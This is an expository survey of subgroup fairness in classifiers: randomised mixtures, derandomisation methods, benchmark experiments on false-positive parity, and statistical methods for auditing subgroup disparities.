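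Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of random draws is likely to differ from its expected value, so we can use it to calculate how many sampled classifiers are enough. Suppose 70% of people are negatives, as in the crime data, so that any classifier's signed violation lies between −0.175 and 0.175. About 2,300 sampled classifiers are then enough to measure one subgroup's violation to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 67,000 are enough for 10⁴⁶ subgroups at once.

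An outside auditor usually has only one recorded decision per person. If the organisation drew a classifier separately for each person, these decisions give a noisy estimate of the mixture's violation. If it drew one classifier for everyone, they show that classifier's violation. In the half-and-half example, the designer could report a violation of zero, calculated from probabilities, while the auditor reported 0.0625, and both would be correct. A log of which classifier made each decision would let the auditor explain the difference.

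### Identical people, different outcomes

Under a mixture, two innocent people with identical records have the same chance of a false positive, but one may lose a benefit while the other keeps it. Cotter and colleagues note that the same person may also get different answers at different times. Some practitioners object to randomisation on ethical grounds, and others because it makes systems hard to test and debug. People can also exploit the randomness. If a spam filter stops an email 99% of the time, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect a few to get through.

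A related objection applies to choosing between models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that a decision is hard to justify on substantive grounds when it depends on which of several equally defensible models an organisation deployed. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase such disagreement, and work showing that combining models into an ensemble can often reduce it without giving up fairness.

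The best-developed defence of randomising concerns scarce goods. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome thinks the weaker claimant should still have some chance, so he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

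This argument does not transfer easily to false positives. No shortage forces a tax office to suspend payments to eligible families, and every innocent person has a claim not to be flagged. Training a mixture for parity also sets people's chances of being flagged so as to reduce error within the parity constraint, and those chances need not match the strength of their claims. The argument fits better when a positive label means being refused something scarce, such as a place on a course.

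Jain and colleagues also argue from uncertainty, and this argument carries over more easily. A deterministic rule makes the same mistakes about the same people every time, and the harm grows when many organisations use the same rule. They report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring software. Suppose two agencies use the same deterministic classifier with an FPR of 10%. Both flag the same 10% of innocent people. If each innocent person instead had an independent 10% chance of being flagged at each agency, 1% would be flagged twice, but 19% would be flagged at least once. Randomising spreads the errors over more people, which helps if repeated exclusion is much worse than a single mistake.

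Supporters of randomising can also appeal to the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. A deterministic threshold gives opposite labels to people just above and just below it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) applies the principle by requiring each person's chance of a positive label to change only gradually with their attributes. It proves that in some settings no deterministic classifier meets this condition, while a threshold drawn from a suitable continuous distribution does. This satisfies people who care about equal chances, but those who care about equal outcomes can still object that two identical people may receive different labels.

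Some mixtures are much more arbitrary than others. One measure is self-consistency, the probability that two independently drawn classifiers agree about a person. If p is the person's chance of a positive label, self-consistency is p² + (1 − p)². It is 50% for everyone under the half-and-half gerrymandered mixture. For an equal mixture of a classifier that flags a quarter of people and one that flags nobody, it is 100% for three quarters of people and 50% for the rest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of models, and that disagreement may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

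Even a deterministic model can give different answers on different hardware. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model's weights, the records and the decision threshold fixed, and changed only how the processor rounded numbers. A faster, less precise setting changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, with about 22 in common. None of these rounding changes altered an audit's verdict in the planned tests, which did not use survey weights. Running a larger model in a compressed format raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54% and turned a failed fairness audit by sex into a pass. The sampling interval for that result included the pass mark, so the verdict was already uncertain. Rounding changed about one decision in 5,000, whereas a mixture can leave a large share of decisions to chance.

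### Turning a mixture into one classifier

Agarwal and colleagues point out that every member of the mixture is a best response to the same multipliers at the solution of the game. A designer who knows those multipliers can recover one member with a single call to the solver. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* does this with the average multipliers from training, which may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the fairness constraints.

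In the earlier two-classifier example, both classifiers have the same penalised error at the optimal multiplier, so the solver may return either one. One has twice the permitted violation, and the other is the constant classifier, which has an error rate of 30%, compared with 22.5% for the mixture. Grid search over the multipliers leaves that choice to the designer. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, grid search closely matched the mixtures on test data but sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data.

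Cotter and colleagues compare ways to turn each person's chance of a positive label into a fixed decision. The standard method, thresholding, labels a person positive if that chance is above one half. It treats similar people alike but can undo the fairness constraint. Suppose the mixture uses the gerrymandered classifier with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. Black men and white women then have a 51% chance of a positive label and everyone else has 49%, so the largest violation in any cell is only 0.00125. Thresholding labels exactly the Black men and white women positive, which restores the gerrymandered classifier and its violation of 0.0625.

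Hashing preserves the overall rates better. A hash function turns each person's record into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the person gets a positive label if their chance of getting one is at least that number. The same record always gets the same label. In the 800-person example, the hash would have to use something besides race and sex, such as a case number, or everyone in a cell would get the same label.

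Cotter and colleagues prove that hashing keeps a chosen list of rates close to the mixture's, but their bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of rates. With 100,000 equally common records behind each rate and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points for four marginal groups. For the 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes-or-no attributes, it exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The bound is this loose because it assumes only that the hash values of any two records are independent. If every record had its own fully independent random number, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error at about 0.9 points for all the conjunctions. An auditor can also measure the hashed classifier's rates directly, because it is deterministic.

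The drawback of hashing is that a trivial change to a record can reverse the decision, so a spammer could beat a hashed filter by adding spaces to an email. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove that hashing can be almost as unfair to similar people as tossing a separate coin for each of them, even if the original mixture gave them nearly identical chances.

Cotter and colleagues' alternative, variable binning, sorts people into clusters of similar records and divides each cluster into bins, one for each classifier in the mixture and sized to match that classifier's weight. On law school data, thresholding changed the gap in true-positive rates between Black students and all students by up to 11 percentage points on new data, compared with 3 for hashing and 2 for variable binning. Variable binning generally needed fewer bins than hashing for the same accuracy,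 so more people with similar records got the same treatment.

Wu and colleagues also study a single random threshold, drawn once and compared with each person's probability of a positive label. This preserves similar treatment almost perfectly but brings back the problem of the single draw. In the 51–49 example, it labels everyone positive with probability 0.49, labels everyone negative with probability 0.49 and restores the gerrymandered classifier with probability 0.02. As a compromise, they propose locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar records the same threshold. It keeps the overall rates close to the mixture's with only a modest loss of similar treatment, but the designer must first supply a measure of similarity between people.

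## What experiments on benchmark data found

Working programs use heuristics instead of the theory's perfect solvers and run for far fewer rounds than its guarantees require, so only experiments can show whether the resulting classifiers are accurate and have small violations. Experiments also provide evidence on whether useful classifiers have subgroup disparities despite equal marginal rates, which the 800-person example could not show.

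The founding experiments date from 2018 and used public datasets that many fairness researchers share.

### Parity between a few groups

Agarwal and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient on four datasets. They trained on a random 75% of each dataset and measured the results on the other 25%.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 | Sex, or sex and race |
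| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffends | Race |
| Law School | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious job | Sex |

The learner used either logistic regression or boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. The limit on each group's gap from the overall rate ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, with no weighting by size. The experiments compared the algorithm with three simpler methods:

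- Post-processing takes a finished classifier and adjusts its scores to remove disparities between groups.
- Reweighting gives training records different weights, so that the protected attribute and the label are no longer related.
- Relabelling changes the labels of training records that the classifier finds hardest to call, then trains again.

On the test data, exponentiated gradient generally matched or beat post-processing, reweighting and relabelling. Post-processing left no disparity distinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors. Reweighting often left substantial disparities. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both error and disparity. Nearly every method greatly reduced disparities with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch data.

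Only part of this evidence concerns false positives. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighting and relabelling only for statistical parity, which left post-processing as the only comparison for equalised odds. They measured disparity in equalised odds as the largest gap in either false-positive or true-positive rates, so their results give an upper limit on the false-positive gap but not its size.

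No experiment had more than four groups. The four-group version of Adult crossed sex with race (white or non-white), so its groups were intersections like the cells in the 800-person example. A program can check every group when there are so few, so these experiments don't show how well an auditor can search a large class of groups.

### A large subgroup class: Communities and Crime

Kearns and colleagues ran the first experiment with a large subgroup class, on the Communities and Crime dataset. Each of its 1,994 records describes a US community, using the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police forces and FBI crime figures for 1995. The classifier predicts whether a community is in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive is a lower-crime community labelled high-crime.

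The researchers chose 18 protected attributes, nearly all about race, including the percentages of residents in several racial groups, the average incomes of those groups and the racial make-up of the police force. Most datasets have only a few protected attributes. Because this one has 18, and they are continuous, linear rules can define an enormous number of subgroups. The learner used linear rules on all 122 attributes, and the auditor used them on the 18 protected ones. Both used the regression heuristic. The multiplier bound C was 10, and the tolerance γ ranged from 0 to 0.029.

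Error and violation swung widely in the early rounds of fictitious play. Most runs had levelled off by round 6,000, and most had roughly converged by round 8,000. In most runs, the violation settled close to the tolerance. The theory predicts this, because a learner with unused tolerance could usually make fewer errors by using it.

Kearns and colleagues then pooled the mixtures from every round and every tolerance, and kept those that no other mixture beat on both error and violation. These ranged from an error rate of 21% with no measured violation to 12% with a violation of 0.025. Even the mixture with no measured violation had an error rate well below the constant classifier's 30%.

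In the follow-up study by Kearns and colleagues, the constraint reduced the false-positive disparity from 0.026 to below 0.005 and raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. Counted in communities, the worst subgroup at first had about 52 more or fewer false positives than the overall rate implied. The constraint cut that difference to under 10, but the classifier misclassified about 80 more communities.

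A classifier with an error rate of 12% misclassifies about 240 communities, so it has at most about 240 false positives. Fifty-two of them, more than a fifth, would have to move into or out of the worst subgroup to bring its false-positive rate to the overall rate.

The frontier probably looks slightly better than it should, because the researchers selected the best of many thousands of mixtures using violations measured by the heuristic auditor. If the auditor missed the worst subgroup in a round, that round looked fairer than it was and was therefore more likely to end up on the frontier.

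### Training for marginal groups only

The follow-up study added three datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Protected attributes | Error of the better constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 128 | 18 | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | 10 | 4 | 49% |
| Student | 396 | 30 | 5 | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | 14 | 3 | 50% |

To test whether marginal parity is enough, Kearns and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm that equalised FPRs across marginal groups only. That algorithm needs a short list of groups, so they split each continuous attribute at its mean. For example, communities with above-average and below-average percentages of Black residents would form one pair of groups. They then ran the subgroup auditor on both sets.

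On the Communities and Crime, Adult and Student datasets, marginal training left much larger subgroup violations than subgroup training did at similar error rates. On Communities and Crime, the difference grew quickly as the constraints became stricter. Fairness gerrymandering therefore arose in ordinary training, without anyone trying to produce it.

Law School was the exception, since marginal training gave almost the same subgroup violations as subgroup training. Marginal parity is not always enough when there are few protected attributes, because the two methods differed greatly on Adult, which has three attributes to Law School's four.

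The three positive results are more secure than the Law School exception, which depends on the auditor having missed nothing. The auditor's regression heuristic is weakest when the marginal rates are nearly equal, and marginal training pushes those rates together, so the auditor may have missed some violations in the Law School data.

On the Student dataset, subgroup training reduced the measured violation to zero and raised error by about two percentage points, while marginal training got the violation no lower than 0.002 and raised error by more than three points. These results deserve little weight because, in a dataset of 396 students, a violation of 0.002 is less than one false positive.

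On every dataset, marginal training made the first large cut in marginal violations with little or no loss of accuracy. On every dataset except Student, cutting marginal violations also reduced subgroup violations, though by less than subgroup training did. In a few cases, marginal training gave a slightly better combination of error and subgroup violation than any on the subgroup frontier. This would be impossible with perfect solvers, because the subgroup algorithm could have chosen the same classifier.

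### When training does not converge

Training converged within a few thousand rounds on the Law School dataset but had not converged after about 180,000 on Adult. There, the error rate was still rising and falling slowly, the violation varied sharply from round to round, and a looser tolerance did not reliably give a lower error rate. Training also converged poorly on Student.

Kearns and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect heuristics, which seems likely, but they did not test the explanation. The size of the subgroup class cannot be the main cause, because Adult has the fewest protected attributes of the four datasets, and the algorithm converged well on Communities and Crime, which has the most. Someone with a new dataset would have to run the algorithm on it to see how it behaves.

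Runs that failed to converge were still useful, because each round produced a mixture with a measurable error rate and violation, and some of those mixtures were good compromises between the two. Kearns and colleagues suggest treating the algorithm in such cases as a way to search for candidate classifiers. A designer who does this has no theorem to rely on and needs an independent audit of the mixture they choose.

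### The brute-force check

Because the auditor might have missed violations throughout training, Kearns and colleagues checked one case by brute force. They trained a classifier on Communities and Crime with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and a tolerance of zero. The heuristic auditor still guided training, but in each round a second auditor also computed the violation for each subgroup defined by 400 pairs of weights, with each weight between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

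In the first round, before any constraint took effect, the largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the 400 subgroups had violations above 0.02. The classifier wrongly labelled communities with many white and few Black residents as high-crime more often than average. By round 7 the disparity had reversed, and by round 13 it had switched back, similar to the back-and-forth between the two players in the 800-person example. The swings then shrank. By round 1,301 no subgroup had a violation above 0.0028, equivalent to about six communities.

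The heuristic auditor was good enough to train with in this case. If it had kept missing a badly treated subgroup, a brute-force search at the end would probably have found a large violation.

The check does not settle the case with 18 attributes, because it used a different classifier, trained against a much smaller subgroup class. Doubling both weights leaves a rule unchanged, so the 400 pairs give only about 240 different rules, all with a threshold of zero. Trying 20 values for each of 18 weights would take about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, far too many to check.

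The two attributes also made the search easy. The false-positive rate initially changed in one direction from mostly white communities to those with more Black residents, so either percentage alone would have helped to predict the false positives. Linear regression can find such patterns, but with 18 attributes there are many more ways for disparities to cancel out when each attribute is considered alone.

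### How much the theorem explains

With C = 10, the theorem about approximate solutions allows violations to exceed the tolerance by at least 0.1. On Communities and Crime, that excess would be about 200 more false positives in one subgroup than the overall rate implies. The largest violation in the brute-force check was 0.028, from a classifier trained with no fairness constraint, so the theorem's bound would have held even if the fairness training had had no effect.

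The low violations are therefore an empirical result for a particular pair of heuristics on particular data, and similar results are not guaranteed elsewhere. The algorithm did come from the theory, however, and on the datasets where training converged, the violation settled near the tolerance, as the theory predicted.

### What the 2018 experiments left untested

Kearns and colleagues measured every result on the training data, treating each dataset as the whole population, because they wanted to study the algorithm's behaviour and not how well its classifiers generalise. This is reasonable for testing an optimisation method, but a linear rule that uses over 100 attributes can fit a lot of chance variation when it is trained on fewer than 2,000 records, so its error rate and fairness violations could both be higher on new communities.

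The datasets were also small. Law School and Adult originally had far more people with one label than the other, so the researchers discarded records at random until the labels were roughly balanced. This changes the size of a violation. In the larger version of Adult used by Boubekraoui and colleagues, about 76% of people are negatives, compared with about 50% in the balanced sample. Discarding negatives at random leaves each subgroup's FPR the same on average, but it reduces the share of the population that is both in the subgroup and negative. A classifier with a violation of 0.01 in the balanced sample would have a violation of about 0.015 in the full data.

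Both the classifiers and the subgroups were linear. The follow-up study proposed giving the learner more flexible models while keeping the subgroups simple, and conjectured that this would lower error at the same violation. It also called for tests on new data and experiments with Follow the Perturbed Leader. Later work has done some of this.

### Exact solvers and held-out data

Němeček and colleagues used integer optimisation to train classifiers under the size-weighted false-positive constraint. They drew 20,000 people at random from each of five US census datasets for California, trained on half and tested on the other half, and repeated this with five different samples. They set the tolerance to 0.01, but lowered it to 0.005 on the Mobility dataset because a classifier trained without a fairness constraint already met 0.01.

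Their program returns a single deterministic classifier, which avoids the problems of mixtures but takes a lot of computing time. They allowed four hours for training, with up to five minutes for each search for a violating subgroup. The table gives the average number of subgroups that the program had to constrain.

| Dataset | Protected attributes | Conjunctions constrained | Linear subgroups constrained |
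|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Travel time | 6 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Mobility | 11 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Employment | 11 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

On the training data, the classifiers met the tolerance almost exactly. On the test data, those trained against conjunctions slightly exceeded it, but mostly stayed below 1.5 times the tolerance, or 0.015 for most datasets. Their violations were well below those of the unconstrained classifier. Classifiers trained against linear subgroups usually met the tolerance on the test data too. They had been trained against a stricter requirement than the one used in the test, because the test audit covered only conjunctions.

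This is the best evidence so far that low subgroup violations can carry over to new people. It also shows that a designer who needs a violation below 0.01 in use should probably train with a tolerance below 0.01.

The same study compared its integer optimisation method with GerryFair, the program by Kearns and colleagues. On the public health coverage data, GerryFair's classifiers were less accurate and violated the constraint even on the training data. On the other datasets, integer optimisation often matched or beat GerryFair's accuracy and limited violations more reliably.

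Němeček and colleagues, however, limited GerryFair to 2,880 rounds to match their own four-hour limit. In 2018, training on Communities and Crime took 6,000 rounds or more to level off, and training on Adult had still not levelled off after 180,000. The comparison is fair for a fixed amount of computing time, especially since GerryFair's runs often took nearly twice as long as planned, but it does not show how GerryFair would have performed if left to converge.

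In a separate test, an exact solver found larger violations than GerryFair's search. The test used samples of 50,000 people and treated their true labels as a classifier's decisions, so it measured disparities in the data under statistical parity, not false-positive disparities. The solver had up to 10,000 seconds and often started from the linear subgroup that GerryFair had found, so it was very unlikely to do worse, but the size of the improvement shows that GerryFair's regression heuristic had stopped well short of the maximum. On the full Employment dataset of 378,817 people, the solver took about 1.3 hours to find a larger violation than GerryFair had.

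A small penalty for using each attribute removed an average of 54% of the classifier's weights when the subgroups were conjunctions and 76% when they were linear, while accuracy mostly stayed about the same. With linear subgroups, the simpler classifiers often had lower violations on the test data too, perhaps because they had fitted less noise.

More complex classifiers were harder to train. In a preliminary run with a single sample, the solver could handle classifiers made of one conjunction, but with three it sometimes had difficulty finding any accurate classifier within the time limit. The method is currently far from able to train neural networks, although an exact search could still audit one after training.

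### Forests, boosted trees and neural networks

Exponentiated gradient can use any learner that accepts weighted records, so it is easier to test with flexible models. Boubekraoui and colleagues tested their generalised version on seven datasets with more than two labels and three with two labels. They used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine.

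For two labels, the new method enforces statistical parity and equalised odds together. The experiments compared it with the original algorithm, which enforces only one of the two at a time, and with plain logistic regression. Three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) and three disparity measures gave nine comparisons. For each method, the table counts the comparisons in which no other method beat it on both predictive performance and disparity.

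| Method | Times unbeaten, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 9 |
| Equalised odds | 8 |
| Both constraints | 7 |
| Statistical parity | 6 |

Plain logistic regression predicted best in every comparison, so reducing disparities always made predictions somewhat worse. On the Adult dataset, enforcing statistical parity alone increased the disparities in error rates. An organisation concerned about false-positive disparities therefore cannot assume that a constraint on positive decisions will reduce them.

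The results were better with more than two labels, where at least one constrained version beat plain logistic regression on both counts in about 90% of comparisons. The best method also depended on the type of model. Exponentiated gradient gave the largest number of unbeaten results with XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, but a method that alters the training data did better with random forests. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that boosting can follow gradual changes in the costs because it learns in small steps, while a forest's abrupt splits turn those changes into noise. If so, the choice of model affects how closely the learner approaches its best reply, and therefore how far the theory applies.

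These experiments give only indirect evidence about false-positive parity. Each dataset had one protected attribute, and the researchers left intersections for future work. None of their measures reports the false-positive rate on its own. One averages the gap in false-positive rates with the gap in true-positive rates, so a 10-percentage-point gap in the first and an equal gap in the opposite direction in the second would count as no disparity.

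Work on neural networks has so far used short lists of groups or studied errors other than false positives. *FairReL* (2026) trains deepfake detectors, for which a false positive is a real face flagged as fake. Its main fairness measure adds up the gaps between the overall FPR and the FPRs of six groups defined by gender and race, giving each group equal weight regardless of size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) trains on intersections while discounting disparities that chance could explain, but it studies true-positive rates.

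Low disparities also need checking against accuracy, because a constant classifier has zero disparity too. In experiments on intersectional groups, *APFEx* (2025) reports disparities of exactly zero on the Heart dataset, where one of its classifiers had 57.6% accuracy. That result means little unless the trained classifier is clearly more accurate than a constant one. On another dataset, the same method reached 84.9% accuracy with disparities of 0.006 and 0.025, which is more convincing.

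Success on one dataset may not carry over to another. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) compared methods, alone and in combination, for reducing disparities in intersectional subgroups. On synthetic data the methods generally worked as intended, and combining them brought larger improvements with a modest loss of performance. On a clinical prediction task the effects varied widely. Some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made matters worse.

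## How sampling error limits an audit

Finding the subgroup with the largest violation in a dataset does not yet show that the classifier treats that subgroup worse in the population the data came from. Whether it does depends on how many people the auditor sampled and how many subgroups the search covered.

Suppose a sample contains 40 negatives from one subgroup and the classifier flags 8 of them, an FPR of 20%. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40) = 0.063, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 12 percentage points. The subgroup's true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 32%.

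This margin is valid for a single subgroup chosen in advance. An auditor who tests 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of flagging each subgroup that has no true disparity. If none of the 1,000 has a true disparity, the auditor will still flag about 50.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

If each of those 1,000 subgroups has 40 negatives and a true FPR of 20%, chance alone will give about one of them an observed FPR of 42.5% or more. An auditor who searched for the highest rate would report an FPR for that subgroup more than twice its true value.

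Even when the disparities are real, the largest violation in a sample tends to overstate the largest true violation. This is because it is at least as large as the sample violation of the truly worst subgroup, which is about right on average. A more thorough search makes the overstatement worse, because trying more subgroups can only raise the maximum. An exact solver is better than a heuristic at finding the worst subgroup in the data, but the violation it reports may overstate the true one by more.

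By contrast, violations measured on the training records tend to be too low, because the learner reduces the violations in those records, including those that arose by chance. This helps explain why Němeček and colleagues' classifiers met the tolerance on their training data but often slightly exceeded it on new people.

### How much data a whole class of subgroups needs

A uniform-convergence bound limits the sampling error for every subgroup at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for a finite list of subgroups. If the overall FPR is known, about 18,000 people are enough to estimate one subgroup's size-weighted violation to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. About 73,000 are enough for all 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes-or-no attributes. The required sample only quadruples because it grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

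Linear rules define infinitely many subgroups, so the bound uses the rules' VC dimension instead of the number of subgroups. The VC dimension is the largest number of people that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. With two attributes it is 3, because linear rules can divide three suitably placed people in all eight ways but can't divide any four people in all sixteen. With 18 attributes it is 19.

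Kearns and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class H and every subgroup in G satisfies

|violation in the sample − violation in the population| ≤ Õ(√{[(VC(H) + VC(G)) · log m + log(1/δ)] / m}),

where m is the number of people in the sample and Õ hides a constant and some logarithmic factors. The sample must grow roughly in proportion to the two VC dimensions added together, and halving the error takes about four times as much data. H matters because training may pick any classifier in the class, and it picks one by looking at the same sample. If the auditor uses new data, the classifier is already fixed and only the complexity of G counts.

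The Communities and Crime experiment shows how much data the bound requires. The VC dimension is 123 for the learner's linear rules on 122 attributes and 19 for the auditor, a total of 142. If the hidden constant is 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound for 1,994 communities is 0.74, although no violation in those data can exceed 0.175. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 24 million records, or 3 million if the classifier is already fixed. Such bounds cover the worst possible population, so real errors are usually much smaller, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size.

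### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate margins of error from the data instead of from a worst-case theorem. Their audit uses records that played no part in training. For false positives, they keep only the negatives and estimate the gap between each subgroup's FPR and the overall FPR, without weighting it by size. They then use the bootstrap, which imitates sampling error by drawing from the sample again:

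1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement.
2. Compute how far each subgroup's gap has moved from its original estimate, and record the largest scaled movement in any subgroup.
3. Repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded movements to set the margins.

Because the margins come from the largest error in each resample, all the bounds should hold simultaneously in about 95% of audits. Subgroups that share members tend to have positively correlated errors, and the bootstrap accounts for this by reproducing the correlation.

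Estimates for small subgroups vary so much that they would determine the margin of error for every subgroup. Multiplying each fluctuation by the square of the subgroup's size stabilises the calculation, but makes the bounds useless for all but the largest subgroups. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the margins so that, above a minimum size such as 1% of the data, they shrink with the square root of the subgroup's size. The guarantee holds for large samples and any class of subgroups with a finite VC dimension, including overlapping subgroups and those defined by linear rules. However, rescaling removes the fixed contribution per person that makes a fast search possible, so the program has to check every subgroup.

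One simulation computed bounds for 55 overlapping intervals of a single variable, with a target of all bounds holding in 90% of audits. Over 200 repetitions, the rescaled bounds all held in 84% of audits with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. The share of acceptable intervals that the method could confirm as such rose from 15% to 74%. The simulation measured squared prediction errors, so it gives no direct figures for false-positive rates.

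### Limiting the share of false flags

An auditor who only wants to identify badly treated subgroups can accept a few mistakes and control the false discovery rate, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This rate is the average share of flags that are wrong, with the share counted as zero when there are no flags. Each subgroup gets a p-value, which is the probability of a disparity at least as large as the observed one if the true disparity is within the permitted limit. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m subgroups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the maximum false discovery rate, and flags the first k subgroups. With 50 subgroups and a maximum rate of 10%, flagging just one subgroup requires a p-value of at most 0.002, while flagging twenty requires the twentieth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.04.

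Cherian and Candès used this procedure to audit the FPRs of the COMPAS risk score for 6,781 defendants. They looked for intersections of race, sex and age group whose FPR was more than 5 percentage points above average, allowing a false-flagging rate of up to 10%. The audit flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. It also found that the disparity affecting Black defendants was mainly among younger ones, which a comparison by race alone could not have shown.

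The procedure is valid for overlapping subgroups when each person's outcome is 0 or 1, as a false positive is. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the overall FPR, but Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work when the auditor estimates it. In 1,000 simulated audits of income predictions, the false-flagging rate stayed well below the permitted 10% at every sample size. Those simulations covered overall error rates and squared errors, and Cherian and Candès did not report the test's power (the share of true violations it detects).

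*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a faster calculation. To test a proposed value for the disparity, the method finds the most nearly equal weights on the records that would make the weighted disparity exactly match that value. If those weights are very unequal, the data are poor evidence for the value. In 2,000 simulated audits with 2, 5 or 10 separate groups and at least 2,000 records, regions meant to contain all the true disparities 95% of the time did so in 94% to 95% of cases, compared with 89% to 93% for the unscaled bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 records, a simplified version of the method ran in about two seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes.

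The flagging test used only two groups and a tolerance of 0.05. The false-flagging rate never exceeded 2%, below the permitted 5%. Power was 56% when the true disparities were 0.075 and 0.225, and 86% when they were 0.15 and 0.45. The outcome was a continuous prediction error. The method can also handle false-positive rates, but its real-data example, on COMPAS, tests predictive value. Its guarantee for flags covers only groups that do not overlap.

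A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" when their test fails to find a disparity. Disparities are harder to find in small samples, so an organisation could earn the certificate by supplying little data. Hypothesis tests can be used without creating this incentive. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* reports fairness metrics that are based on hypothesis tests and encourage developers to gather more data. Cherian and Candès confirm a subgroup as acceptable only if the data rule out an unacceptable disparity, so a small sample makes confirmation harder.

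*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that researchers developed this kind of inference for fixed prediction models. A finished mixture of classifiers counts as a fixed model if the organisation draws a classifier separately for each person, because each decision is then a separate 0-or-1 outcome.

### Testing against a tolerance

With enough data, even a trivial disparity is statistically significant. If a subgroup has 100,000 negatives and the overall FPR is 20%, a gap of 0.25 percentage points is significant. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a limit chosen in advance. Their limit applies to the gap itself, whereas γ applies to the gap weighted by subgroup size.

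The paper offers a strict test for formal findings of a violation, where a false accusation is harmful, and more sensitive tests for early warnings, where missing a violation is worse. It compares the tests on 1,000 simulated people split into 26 separate groups, or about 38 per group. Outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, the tolerance was 0.25 and the permitted false-flagging rate was 5%. The table shows the results for normally distributed outcomes over 100 repetitions.

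| | Strict test | Most sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any false flag, no disparities | 0% | 30% |
| Chance of any false flag, all groups exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 90% |
| Violations found, all groups 0.20 above the tolerance | 12% | 46% |
| Violations found, all groups 0.35 above the tolerance | 62% | 79% |
| Violations found, all groups 0.50 above the tolerance | 91% | 95% |

These outcomes are continuous, but the results convert roughly to false-positive rates. At an FPR of 20%, a 0-or-1 outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the tolerance is about 10 percentage points and an excess of 0.20 adds another 8. In groups of this size, the strict test would miss nearly nine in ten subgroups whose FPR was 18 points above the overall rate. The sensitive test would find almost half of them, but it also raises false alarms, so an auditor needs new data before accusing anyone.

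The false-flagging guarantee applies only to the strict test and to groups that do not overlap. It also assumes that the auditor knows the comparison rate, which for false positives is the overall FPR. In the COMPAS example, which again concerns predictive value, the strict test found with 90% confidence that Black and white defendants differed by at least 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to show a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3 points, and the data cannot determine which tolerance is right.

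### The resolution limit

Some subgroups are so small that no observed disparity could be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a resolution limit. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, defines the limit more generally as the smallest disparity an auditor can detect in a subgroup of a given size.

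Ferrara and colleagues calculate how many members of a group must receive an unfavourable decision before the disparity is significant at the 5% level. If 30% of the population receives the unfavourable decision, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must receive it. If half the population receives it, 9 of the 10 must. If 90% of the population receives it, the disparity can be significant only in a group of at least 35, all of whom must receive the decision.

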